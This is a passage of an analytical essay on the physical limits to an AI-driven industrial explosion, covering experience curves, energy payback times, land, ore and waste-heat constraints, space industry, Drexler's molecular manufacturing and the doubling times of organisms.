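Cheaper robots alone would do little to speed up growth, because robots and data centres make up less than 2 per cent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Buildings, steelworks and power plants would have to become cheaper too. If a fifth of the cost of capital never fell, nine doublings would take 6 years instead of 5.25, and growth could never become more than five times as fast as at the start. A half-year construction delay that never shrank would lengthen the nine doublings to 6.1 years.

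Experience also accumulates slowly in old industries. Makers of humanoid robots can double their cumulative production quickly because they have made so few, while steelmakers have over a century of production behind them. An industry that has long grown at 3 per cent a year has a cumulative production of about 33 times its current yearly output. If its yearly output suddenly began to double every year, its cumulative production would take more than seven years to double three times. Its costs would therefore first halve after about seven doublings of yearly output, rather than the three in the simple calculation.

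AI could shorten this by learning more from each machine than human engineers do. If it learned ten times as much, the effect might be a one-time jump, as if production had already doubled another 3.3 times. If costs halve with every three doublings, that jump would make growth a little over twice as fast. AI might instead make the whole experience curve steeper, in which case its advantage would keep growing. We can't tell from past experience curves which is more likely, because they come from industries that people ran.

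It is also unclear how much of the fall in cost comes from increased production. Costs fell while firms were making more, but also while they were doing research and other technologies were improving. If research caused most of the fall, a rapid rise in the number of factories would bring less improvement than the curves predict, unless research sped up as well. Davidson and Hadshar allow for the possibility that AI research improves technology before an industrial explosion begins, in which case even the first doublings could be faster than their estimate of about a year.

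## Energy, raw materials and heat

Manufacturing takes energy, and so does building power plants, which limits how fast production can double however much manufacturers learn from experience. The fourth premise is about a separate limit, the number of times production can double before it runs out of sunlight, ores or ways to get rid of heat. An industry that doubled every two weeks would reach this limit on Earth in about four months, while one that doubled every ten years could continue for most of a century.

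### How fast an energy supply can copy itself

The energy payback time of a power source is the time it takes to deliver as much energy as its builders used to make it. Suppose that a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, it yields a tenth of a new panel each day, so the number of panels can grow by at most 0.1 a day and takes at least 6.9 days to double. In general,

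*g* ≤ 1 / *T*

where *T* is the payback time. This holds even if everything except energy is free. An economy can outgrow its energy supply only by using energy more efficiently.

In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion* (June 2026), Binder calculates payback times from the American input-output tables. Solar farms built with today's methods have a payback time of about 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. In his model, apparently before any allowance for delays, a fully automated economy could grow at 1.15 a year with today's mix of fuels. Running it entirely on electricity from solar farms would cut that rate to 0.48 and raise the doubling time from 7 months to 17.

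Binder's earlier growth rates therefore assume an economy that still burns a lot of oil, gas and coal. Unless solar power improves, an actor racing its rivals would have a strong reason to burn fossil fuels first and deal with the effects on the climate later.

Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steelworks would then limit growth.

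#### The minimum energy of a material

To shorten the payback time, a designer can use less energy per kilogram of material or use fewer kilograms. Physics allows only small reductions in the energy per kilogram. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron oxide, and separating the iron from the oxygen takes a minimum amount of energy, whatever the method. Chemists call this minimum the Gibbs free energy of synthesis. For most materials, it is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram.

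Making a kilogram of steel takes at least about 6.6 MJ of energy, and producers now use about 13 MJ. Aluminium takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram, and producers use 76 MJ, though that includes energy lost in generating the electricity. The most efficient plants use up to about twice the minimum for both metals, and decades of engineering have hardly narrowed the gap.

The theoretical minimum energy for producing copper is below zero, because its sulphide ores release energy as the sulphur oxidises. But miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tons of rock for each ton of copper, which takes far more energy than the chemistry.

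#### A solar system made to be copied

Binder gets most of his speed from using less material. Manufacturers build today's solar panels to last 25 years, and most of a panel's mass protects it for that long. He instead designs a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. Machines would unroll it on the ground and staple it down. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a class of crystals that absorb light so well that half a micrometre is enough.

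A square metre of this film takes 4.08 MJ to make and delivers an average of 40 watts, so it generates the energy used to make it in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours. With batteries for the night and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, the whole system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to make it. Almost two-thirds of that time is due to the cables, pylons and voltage converters.

The film and cables also need factories, which take energy to build. In an economy that grows at the rate *g*, the average machine is only 1/*g* old, so it has had little time to earn back the energy in it. Binder's equation for this is

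*g* × *T* + *g*² × *C* = 1

Here *T* is the payback time without factories, 10.4 days. To find *C*, he multiplies each production step's share of *T* by the time its machines take to process as much energy as went into building them, then adds the results. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days, and a smelting cell takes about 16 days to process that much energy. The total is 154 days squared, which gives a *g* of 0.054 a day.

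| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| Energy to make the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days |
| Energy to build the factories as well | 13 days |
| Delays in production and construction as well | 16 days |
| Factories that need as much capital as today's, without delays | 32 days |

#### What nobody has tested

No one has built this system. Binder designed it with the help of Claude, which also estimated the size and construction time of 36 kinds of plant. By these estimates, most would take two or three weeks to build. If they all took 168 days, as Tesla's Shanghai plant did, Binder's equation would give a doubling time of about a month.

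The lifetimes of the parts are also uncertain. Nobody yet makes the double-layered perovskite cells on a large scale, and they would have to survive a year of weather under a very thin coating. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They depend on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last 8,760 hours, or one year. Binder says a simpler catalyst would lower the batteries' efficiency only from 55 to 50 per cent.

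Short part lifetimes would matter little while the system was growing. If it doubled every 16 days and its parts failed after two months, failed parts would be only about 7 per cent of everything built so far. Short lifetimes would matter more once growth stopped, because replacing the whole system every two months would take 17 per cent of its energy, compared with 3 per cent if it lasted a year.

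A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only energy. Binder writes that robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains and may well be harder to copy quickly. An advanced chip spends 90 days in production. In that time, an economy that doubled every 16 days would grow almost fiftyfold, so its chip plants would need to start almost fifty chips for every one the economy could use on the day they started. Doubling in weeks is therefore a ceiling on how fast an energy supply can grow, and Binder does not offer it as a forecast for the whole economy. But in his model based on existing technology, energy is the slowest sector to copy, and there seems to be no physical reason it must stay so slow.

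### How many doublings fit on Earth

People now use about 18 terawatts (TW) of power, or 18 trillion watts. Sunlight at a good site averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night, and Binder's panels would turn a fifth of it into electricity. If they covered all the land on Earth, they would deliver about 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts (PW), which is 333 times present use, or 8.4 doublings.

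This estimate is clearly too generous, since the land includes every farm, forest and city as well as Antarctica, and most of it gets less sun than a good site. But even a large correction changes the number of doublings only moderately, because halving the estimate removes just one.

| Source of power | Power (PW) | Multiple of today's use | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's panels on a tenth of the land | 0.6 | 33 | 5.1 |
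| Binder's panels on all land | 6 | 333 | 8.4 |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 10 | 556 | 9.1 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 200 | 11,111 | 13.4 |

Estimates of the panels' yield also differ. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) estimates that meeting humanity's current energy use would take panels on about 2.4 per cent of land, while Binder's figures imply 0.3 per cent. If the higher figure is right, covering all the land would allow only 5.4 doublings of current energy use, and covering every ocean with floating panels would add another 1.8.

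The 5 per cent in the table is from Forethought's note, in which Davidson and Hadshar calculate how many humanoid robots the Earth could support. If each ran on 100 watts, like a human body, 10 PW would power 100 trillion of them. That is a billion times the number of humanoids ever made, or 30 doublings. Total energy use has room for only the 9 doublings in the table, but humanoids can double more often because they use almost none of the world's energy today. Davidson and Hadshar also write that energy use could rise by three to four orders of magnitude. The upper end of that range would take almost all the sunlight that reaches the planet.

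These counts are for the whole world. An actor with 1 per cent of the world's energy supply could double that supply 6.6 more times, but only if it could also use everyone else's land. A crowded industrial country limited to its own territory would run out of room sooner than the world as a whole.

Five to eight doublings is enough to transform the world, but at one doubling a year, solar power would cover all the land in under nine years. The very fast growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect from experience might never happen, because the land may run out before costs fall far enough. They acknowledge this problem, but their calculation that the number of robots could double in less than a day before reaching the limit relies on robots having 30 doublings left. The mines, factories and power plants that robots need are already large, so they have far fewer doublings in which to improve.

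### Scarce elements and poorer ores

Binder also lists the elements his solar power system would need and compares them with known reserves, the deposits that miners can profitably extract today. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Element | Reserves (million tons) | Needed for 6 PW (million tons) | Power when reserves run out (PW) | Doublings before then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
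| Caesium | at most 0.19 | 18.3 | 0.06 | 1.8 |
| Iodine | 6.3 | 541 | 0.07 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 6.0 | 73.9 | 0.5 | 4.7 |
| Nickel | 140 | 1,546 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| Copper | 980 | 5,269 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Iron | 87,000 | 163,971 | 3.2 | 7.5 |

Binder's own figures suggest that copper would run short before panels covered most of the land, which is when he expects a shortage. Reserves would run out when panels covered less than a fifth of the land, and even the 1,500 million tons in the wider estimate, which includes deposits not worth mining today, would run out at 28 per cent. Motors, chips and buildings would need copper too. The table also counts only the first set of equipment. Since Binder designs everything to last a year, an economy of this size would have to recycle nearly all its metal.

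Reserves are a poor guide to the final limit, however, because they grow when prices rise and miners turn to poorer ores. Poorer ores slow growth but don't stop it. Copper accounts for only 0.38 days of the 10.4-day payback time of Binder's system. If copper took ten times as much energy to produce, the payback time would rise to 13.8 days, and the doubling time, with factories included, would rise from 13 days to 16. The extra capital he allows for mining and energy in today's industry also cuts the growth rate by only about a tenth.

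Engineers can also replace a scarce element or get it from another source. Seawater contains more than enough iodine for 6 PW, though at a higher cost, and Binder thinks perovskite cells without caesium should be possible. Aluminium can carry current instead of copper. Replacements usually have drawbacks. Binder chose silicon for the switches in his voltage converters because high-quality silicon carbide takes too long to grow. That choice made the converters' iron cores about 2.7 times as heavy.

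Davidson and Hadshar go further and guess that raw materials will not hold growth back. They point out that past shortages never capped economic growth. They also argue that capable "robots" need no rare elements, because the human body consists mostly of carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen. The history is only weak evidence, because economies that grew by a few per cent a year had decades to find substitutes. In an economy that doubled every year, iodine would run short within two years. The human body shows what is possible in principle, but nobody knows how to build a robot that way. Davidson and Hadshar accept that materials might still become a bottleneck along the way.

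Oil differs from metals because nobody can recycle it. If reserves would last *R* years at today's rate of use, and use grows at the rate *g*, they last

*t* = ln(1 + *g* × *R*) / *g*

years. Oil reserves are roughly 50 times annual consumption. If consumption doubled every year, they would last 5.2 years, and twice the reserves would last 6.1. Coal and gas would extend this somewhat, but burning all the fossil carbon in reserves, about a trillion tons, would release some 3.7 trillion tons of carbon dioxide. Fossil fuels could thus power the first few doublings but not many more.

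### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so if people add heat, the planet warms until it radiates the extra amount.

Humanity's waste heat currently warms the Earth very little. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But waste heat would reach 2.7 after only about six doublings. An extra 6 PW of heat would average about 12 watts per square metre over the whole Earth.

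Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with the formula

Δ*T* / *T*₀ = (1 + 4*Q* / (*S* × (1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1

*T*₀ is the present average temperature of 288 kelvin, *Q* is the added heat, *S* is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and *A* is the share of that sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). A *Q* of 12 watts per square metre gives a warming of about 3.5 degrees.

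The true figure would probably be much higher, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air, which traps more heat. *Thermal emissions and climate change* (Cowern and Ahn, 2008) equates nearly 3 watts per square metre with an eventual warming of 3 to 4 degrees. At the same ratio, 12 watts per square metre would bring 12 to 16 degrees. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 degrees could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 degrees could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

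#### Solar and nuclear heat

How much heat a power source adds to the Earth depends on where its energy comes from. Nuclear and fossil fuels release stored energy, all of which becomes new heat. This includes the waste heat from generating electricity, which in a nuclear plant is usually at least as much as the electricity itself. Solar panels capture sunlight that was already reaching the Earth, most of which the ground would have absorbed anyway. They add only the heat from the extra sunlight they absorb that the ground would have reflected.

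Cowern and Ahn put this as

added heat = (*a*ₜ − *a*ₚ) × sunlight falling on the panels

where *a*ₜ is the share of sunlight that the terrain reflects and *a*ₚ the share that the panels reflect. Terrain typically reflects 10 to 40 per cent, while most panels reflect very little.

Binder's panels convert a fifth of the sunlight they capture into electricity, so they must capture five units of sunlight for each unit of electricity. If they reflected 30 percentage points less sunlight than the ground, they would add 1.5 units of heat for each unit of electricity. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to only 30 per cent of the power they capture, because they count all the captured sunlight as useful power.

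| Source of 6 PW of electricity | Heat added (watts per square metre of Earth) |
|---|---|
| Solar, panels reflect 10 points less than the ground | 6 |
| Solar, 20 points less | 12 |
| Solar, 30 points less | 18 |
| Nuclear, 50% efficient | 24 |
| Nuclear, 35% efficient | 34 |

Solar power therefore adds less heat than nuclear power in every case here, but the added heat stays below 12 watts only if the panels are not much darker than what they cover. Panels darken the ground most in bright deserts, where the sun is strongest. More efficient panels would help, because they need less sunlight. Cowern and Ahn also suggest offsetting dark panels with white surfaces elsewhere, and using panels that reflect the infrared light they can't use, which might even cool the planet.

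Industry could keep growing after its heat output passed a level safe for people. The oceans delay the full warming by decades or more, so an industry that doubled every year could far exceed that level before people felt the whole effect. Many machines can also work in temperatures that would kill people, and an owner with no concern for people might just pay to cool the equipment and keep expanding.

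Waste heat would eventually force even that owner to stop. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith calculate when it would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. The time in years is about 10 divided by the growth rate. At 15 per cent a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, it would take 67 years, and with yearly doubling a little over 14. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, notes that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before then, and that the calculation seems to leave out the energy used to build the data centres.

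Such extrapolations show what would happen if growth continued, without predicting that it will. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that energy use growing at its historical rate would boil the Earth's surface in just over 400 years. According to UC San Diego, he meant to show that such growth could not continue.

### Whether thermodynamics rules out an explosion

Some critics, including Carsten Herrmann-Pillath, believe that thermodynamics would stop AI from setting off explosive economic growth. His paper *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* begins with Landauer's principle, which sets the least heat a computer must release when it erases a bit of information. Real computers release far more, and he suspects that large language models are especially wasteful. He argues that if engineers made them more efficient, people would use them more, so their total energy use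 would still rise.

The argument doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Each computation releases a minimum amount of heat, so growth has to end, but this doesn't establish whether it will end after one doubling or ten. AI used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. Even if computing eventually took half of all energy, the rest of the economy would still have the other half, a loss of only one doubling.

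Herrmann-Pillath's ecological objection is stronger. Faster production means more mining and waste, and he asks whether anyone needs so many new products. Covering all the land with solar panels would replace its farms and forests, so a society that wanted to keep those would have to stop several doublings short of the physical limit. If it would give up at most a tenth of the land, it would have room for about five doublings. But this is a reason for people to limit growth, and it has an effect only if they have the power to do so.

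Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, share the worry about heat but oppose halting growth. They hope AI will make room for more computing by reducing the energy that people waste through bad management, poor planning and war. AI could surely remove some of this waste, but that would make little room. Even eliminating *all* of today's energy use would free only 18 TW, a small fraction of what an economy a hundred times larger would need.

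Many economists argue that growth can continue after energy use levels off, because people can produce more value with the same energy. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, Malani tries to reconcile their view with that of natural scientists, using a model that combines economics and physics. *Waste-heat and economic growth in the very long run* presents a model in which growth lasts only if people deal with waste heat.

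This dispute matters less for exponential manufacturing than for living standards. A better film or medicine may be worth more without using more energy, but a factory that makes twice as much steel needs nearly twice as much energy, because steelmakers already use close to the physical minimum per tonne. Across the whole economy, energy use per dollar of output has fallen by only about 1.1 per cent a year in recent decades. At that pace, output per unit of energy doubles every 63 years. AI could speed this up considerably, especially in computing, where energy use is still far above the physical minimum.

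### Industry in space

Industry could escape the limits on land and heat by moving off the Earth. Sunlight above the atmosphere is almost seven times as strong as the average at a good site on the ground, and panels can be placed where night never interrupts it. The Sun's entire output is about 63 billion times the 6 PW that Binder's panels could collect on land. That allows another 36 doublings, which would take only 36 years at one doubling a year.

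The energy would have to be used in space, though. Balbi and Lingam note that directing extra sunlight to the Earth's surface would warm the planet further. Power beamed down from orbit would do the same, so industry would have more room to grow in space, but energy consumption on Earth would still be limited.

*Intelligence Is Eating The World*, a newsletter article, lists SpaceX, Google, Nvidia and Amazon among the companies working on putting data centres in orbit. Zhu and Zhu mention a recent proposal by Elon Musk, but warn that cooling is harder in space than people assume, because there is no air or water to carry heat away. Large data centres would need radiators covering several square kilometres.

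Those radiators are less of an obstacle than they sound, because they need less area than the solar panels that supply the power. A surface at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, radiates roughly 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a data centre that used a gigawatt would need a little over one square kilometre of radiator. It would need almost three square kilometres of solar panels at 25 per cent efficiency.

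Zhu and Zhu also point out that rocket launches heat the Earth, so a satellite has to run long enough to make up for its own launch. For example, if a rocket burned 500 MJ of fuel for every kilogram it carried, and the satellite generated 50 watts per kilogram, the satellite would take about four months to generate as much energy as its launch used. Launch energy therefore does not rule out rapid growth in orbit.

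A data centre in orbit still depends on factories on the ground for its chips and panels. Getting past the Earth's limits would mean moving the factories to space too, and nobody has built a factory there that could make most of its own parts.

Space industry would also start from almost nothing. People have made about 1.1 trillion tons of buildings, roads and machines on Earth. A 100-ton lunar factory like NASA's would need 33 doublings to match that, which would take 67 years if it doubled every two years, as its designers assumed. Sending 10,000 tons from Earth instead would save only 13 of those years. Unless lunar factories could copy themselves much faster, industry on Earth would reach its limits long before space industry became large enough to matter.

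## Molecular machines and biological growth

Moving industry into space would make room for more doublings, and smaller machines might make each doubling much faster. Smaller machines could also change who is able to start such an industry. The lunar factory needed a 100-ton seed, and a self-sufficient industry on Earth probably needs the resources of a large state. If machines the size of a living cell could copy themselves, the seed might weigh a microgram. It would reach 100 tons after 47 doublings, which would take less than seven weeks at one doubling a day. Once such machines had been invented, a company or even a single laboratory could grow an industry instead of buying one.

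### Why small machines work faster

Drexler set out the main argument in his textbook *Nanosystems* (1992). Suppose that an arm one metre long makes one movement a second, and that each movement delivers a part weighing a ten-thousandth as much as the arm. The arm handles its own mass in 10,000 seconds. If every dimension shrinks tenfold and the arm moves at the same speed in metres per second, each movement covers a tenth of the distance and takes a tenth of the time. The part is still a ten-thousandth of the arm's mass, so the arm now handles its own mass in 1,000 seconds. In general,

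time = (mass of arm / mass of part) × (distance moved / speed)

The first ratio stays the same as the arm shrinks, and the distance falls in proportion to its size.

| Length of arm | Movements per second | Time to handle its own mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 2.8 hours |
| 10 centimetres | 10 | 17 minutes |
| 1 millimetre | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 100 nanometres (ten-thousandths of a millimetre) | 10 million | 1 millisecond |

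Drexler's own design for an arm of about the smallest size is much slower than the figure in the last row. It contains 4 million atoms and makes a million movements a second. If each movement placed one atom, the arm would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains. He had it move at only a centimetre a second because faster movement would generate far more heat. A whole factory needs much besides arms, and he calculated that one would take about 1,000 seconds to make its own mass.

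That figure is for a factory with unlimited power. Drexler estimated that building a kilogram of product would use about 100 MJ, so a kilogram of machinery that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would need 100 kilowatts. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder expects from his thin solar film, this would take 2,500 square metres of film weighing 250 kilograms, so the machines would spend most of their time making film. In the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder concludes that nanomachines that store power overnight and send it long distances would still take weeks to double their energy supply. He can't rule out a doubling time of several days if they did all their work locally.

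### Drexler's proposal and Smalley's objections

In molecular manufacturing, a machine would hold a reactive molecule on the tip of a tool and press it against a chosen spot on the workpiece to form a bond, whereas ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide at random. Larger machines would join the resulting parts into blocks, and the blocks into products. One of Drexler's designs is a planetary gear of about 3,500 atoms, according to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). For comparison, hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, has about 10,000 atoms.

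Heat makes every arm vibrate, so the arm has to be stiff. Its tip is typically displaced by the square root of *kT*/*s*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *s* the stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. With a hundredth of that stiffness, the typical displacement would exceed the distance between atoms. This is one reason Drexler wanted to build with materials like diamond.

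The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. He argued against the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001 and exchanged letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003.

In his "fat fingers" objection, Smalley argued that controlling a reaction means controlling every atom near it, which would take many tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would not all fit. Drexler replied that his machines need no such fingers, because the tool holds one reactive group and the solid workpiece holds its own atoms in place. Ribosomes, the structures that build proteins in cells, also join molecules in a set order without gripping every atom. Drexler's answer seems right, and in 2003 Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry.

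The **"sticky fingers"** problem is that an atom might stay stuck to the tool. Drexler's remedy is to choose a tool that binds the atom less strongly than the workpiece does. Experiments have since shown this kind of transfer with a few elements, but each new reaction needs a suitable tool, and nobody knows how many useful reactions have one.

Smalley accepted that enzymes can assemble molecules, but he pointed out that they work in water and asked how they could make steel or crystalline silicon. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and would move parts on dry conveyors. Other defenders noted that some enzymes also work in organic solvents. Proteins also help to form solids unlike themselves, such as bone and wood. But bone and wood are not metals or semiconductors, so Smalley's objection is still a good one against a factory built only from biological parts.

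Smalley's last main argument was that pushing two molecules together doesn't guarantee the desired reaction, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. Drexler replied that careful positioning makes the desired reaction much likelier than its alternatives. That must be true of some reactions, but neither man had the experimental evidence to show whether enough of them are reliable enough for manufacturing.

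Smalley also calculated that one machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to place a mole of atoms, which for carbon weighs 12 grams. This is why Drexler's approach needs vast numbers of machines. Twelve grams of his arms could in principle place 12 grams of carbon in about four seconds. But building the first 12 grams of arms requires exponential growth from a much smaller start.

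Errors would matter even more than in a robot workshop. If each placement succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, only 3 per cent of gears with 3,500 atoms would come out perfect. For an arm with 4 million atoms, the error rate would have to be about one per billion placements for 99.6 per cent of arms to come out perfect. Some products could tolerate a few misplaced atoms, and machines could check the parts and discard bad ones. Cells do both, so they can function even though their ribosomes make a mistake every few thousand steps.

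#### The 2006 assessment

The US Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to examine whether molecular-scale manufacturing was feasible. Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), neither endorsed nor ruled out Drexler's proposals. The committee accepted that people could calculate what such systems might do in theory, but said nobody could reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

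Those unknowns include everything that determines a doubling time. Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds is therefore a calculation about a design, and is much less certain than Binder's growth rates, which are based on existing factories.

### What experimenters have achieved

Physicists have moved single atoms since 1989, when researchers at IBM used a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument with an extremely fine tip, to write the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Later work came closer to manufacturing:

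| Year | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Cornell University | Bonded single carbon monoxide molecules to single iron atoms |
| 2003 | Osaka University | Pulled a silicon atom from a surface and put one back, using only mechanical force |
| 2008 | Osaka and partners | Swapped tin and silicon atoms between tip and surface at room temperature |
| 2012 | University of New South Wales | Built a transistor around one precisely placed phosphorus atom |
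| 2016 | Delft University of Technology | Stored a kilobyte by arranging chlorine atoms on copper |

The Osaka results answer the strongest form of the sticky-fingers objection, because the tip did release its atoms. But all of these experiments placed atoms on or just beneath a flat surface, usually in a vacuum and often at very low temperatures. They were also slow. At one atom a second, which is fast for this kind of work, placing the 4 million atoms of Drexler's arm would take 46 days.

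Chemists and biologists have had more success with softer materials. In 2013, a group at the University of Manchester made a molecule that travels along a track and links three amino acids in order, though it takes many hours to do what a ribosome does in under a second. In 2018, researchers in Munich built an arm from DNA that electric fields could swing to a chosen position within milliseconds. Protein design has advanced furthest. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins unlike any in nature, and AI has made this work much faster.

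As of 2026, nobody appears to have used a tip to build a three-dimensional diamond part, let alone a machine that can make another machine. Progress with proteins and DNA suggests that the first useful molecular factories may look more like modified biology than Drexler's gears. If so, they would share some of biology's limits.

### Factories without free-roaming replicators

In their 2004 paper, Phoenix and Drexler argued that a molecular industry could grow fast without tiny robots that feed themselves and multiply. The fear of grey goo rests on the assumption that such robots are necessary. Their proposed nanofactory is a fixed machine, perhaps small enough to fit on a desk. Its owner supplies purified chemicals and electricity, and a computer sends it instructions. Inside, rows of tiny devices each do one job, and none of them can copy itself.

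A free-roaming replicator would also need to find food, digest it, move around, power itself and carry its own instructions. These abilities add size and complexity without making the factory more productive, so an engineer has little reason to include them. Phoenix and Drexler therefore thought governments could ban such replicators without losing much. They added that someone might still build one on purpose, with great difficulty, but that ordinary weapons made with the new technology would be easier to make and more tempting.

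The argument implies that accidents are less likely, but it doesn't rule out exponential growth, since nanofactories could still make more nanofactories. A nanofactory that its owner controls could be worse for the distribution of power than grey goo, which is of no use to anyone.

The owner would still depend on suppliers of chemicals and power. But if the factory needed only a few common chemicals, closure would be easier than with ordinary industry. Many firms sell such chemicals, so cutting off the supply would be much harder than withholding a lithography machine.

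#### How fast runaway machines could spread

Robert Freitas made the first detailed study of a widely feared accident in which self-copying machines convert all living matter into more of themselves. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), he found that how quickly this could happen depends mainly on waste heat.

Freitas used Drexler's figure of 100 MJ per kilogram for the heat the machines would release. Half of all the growth happens in the last doubling, so the machines would release the most heat then. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4 degrees, which Freitas considered close to the threshold for immediate detection, they would need about 20 months. Faster machines would heat the planet more and be detected sooner. If nobody stopped them and they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling alone could take about 12 days.

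Freitas concluded that careful monitoring would give early warning in every case he examined, and that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident. His conclusion depends on someone keeping watch and having a defence ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* says effective defences are feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that a defence powerful enough to work would be too dangerous to use.

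Yudkowsky and Soares dispute Freitas's estimates of speed, arguing that one of his calculations, for machines living on air and sunlight, assumed heavier radiation shielding than such machines would need. They suggest that converting the biosphere might take anywhere from three hours to thirty days. They may be right about the shielding, but the machines would still produce heat. By Freitas's own figures, to finish in three hours without boiling the oceans' surface, they would have to use over a hundred times less energy per kilogram than he assumed, and he knew of no design that came close to that.

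### What organisms prove

Living things show that small self-copying machines are possible. An alga a few thousandths of a millimetre across takes in carbon dioxide, water, salts and sunlight, and makes every part of a new alga. No factory has achieved this full closure. The alga's ribosomes can make any protein for which they receive instructions.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it grows on |
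|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes | ready-made nutrients |
| Fastest microalgae | about 2 hours | light, carbon dioxide, salts |
| Many other microalgae | 10 to 20 hours | light, carbon dioxide, salts |
| Duckweed | 1.3 to 4.5 days | light, carbon dioxide, salts |
| Fruit flies | about 1 day | ready-made food |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | ready-made food |

Davidson and Hadshar use the last two rows to judge how fast an industrial explosion could eventually become. They set bacteria aside as too simple to build complex machines. They treat fruit flies, which have brains and respond to what they sense, as proof that something capable of sophisticated behaviour can double in days. They offer rats as a more cautious comparison in case flies are too weak and simple. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable limit on how fast robots could double. Davidson and MacAskill also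 discuss the case for weekly doubling in the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*

The fly figure is a naive count, as they say themselves. A fly takes seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay 100 eggs a day. If half of the eggs are female and all survive, the steady growth rate *g* satisfies

50 × e^(−7*g*) / *g* = 1

so *g* is 0.63 a day, a doubling time of 1.1 days. If nine eggs in ten died, it would still be only 1.9 days. The arithmetic is sound, and the weakness lies in the step from flies to factories.

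#### Food and surroundings

A fly eats sugar and yeast that other organisms have made, much as von Neumann's machine builds itself from a sea of ready-made parts. An industry that fed on living things in the same way would quickly run out of them and have to use rock and air, which take much more energy to process. Algae and duckweed are better evidence because they start from simple ingredients, but they still need those ingredients dissolved in water or mixed in air.

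Cells also work only in a narrow range of temperatures, since heat destroys their proteins, so no cell can smelt aluminium, which requires a molten bath at over 900°C. Binder adds that algae can't generate electricity, hold a large structure together or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power a real economy.

Organisms can partly get around these limits by making things that are not alive, as trees do with wood and humans do with furnaces. Davidson and Hadshar similarly imagine machines that multiply first and later switch to building larger and more complex machines, either by built-in instinct or on instructions from an AI, though they note that flies cannot be programmed. Such a switch seems possible, but the time needed to build everything else then has to be added to the small machines' doubling time. Humans are the only organisms that have built an industry,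 and their population takes decades to double.

#### Crowding

Small organisms grow fast partly because they have a large surface for their mass, through which they take in light and food and lose heat. They lose this advantage when they crowd together. Suppose a pond gets an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, its algae turn 3 per cent of this into growth, and dry algae contain 20 MJ per kilogram. Each square metre can then add about 26 grams of dry algae a day. If 10 grams are enough to catch all the light, they can double in a little over nine hours, but 100 grams would take almost four days and a kilogram 39 days. Once the algae catch all the light, growth stops being exponential, because more algae only shade the others.

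They can keep doubling quickly only by spreading out. At 10 grams per square metre, a layer over all the land on Earth would weigh about 1.5 billion tons, nearly as much as the world's annual steel production. That is far more than a small group would need to become powerful, but less than 1/700 of the mass of what people have built. Machines could use light more efficiently than algae, and a power cable could bring them energy from elsewhere, but the cable and its power station would then have to double too.

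Size also explains less about how fast organisms grow than it seems to. University of Almería's *Microalgal Growth Kinetics* attributes the fast growth of microalgae to their simplicity, since they have no leaves, stalks or flowers to grow before they can reproduce. R&D World reports a study in which populations of a few large algae outgrew the same mass of many small ones when light and nutrients were plentiful, though the small ones did better in dim light. The study suggests that a smaller machine is not always faster, but it compared only algae, so it can't show that a factory would copy itself as fast as a cell.

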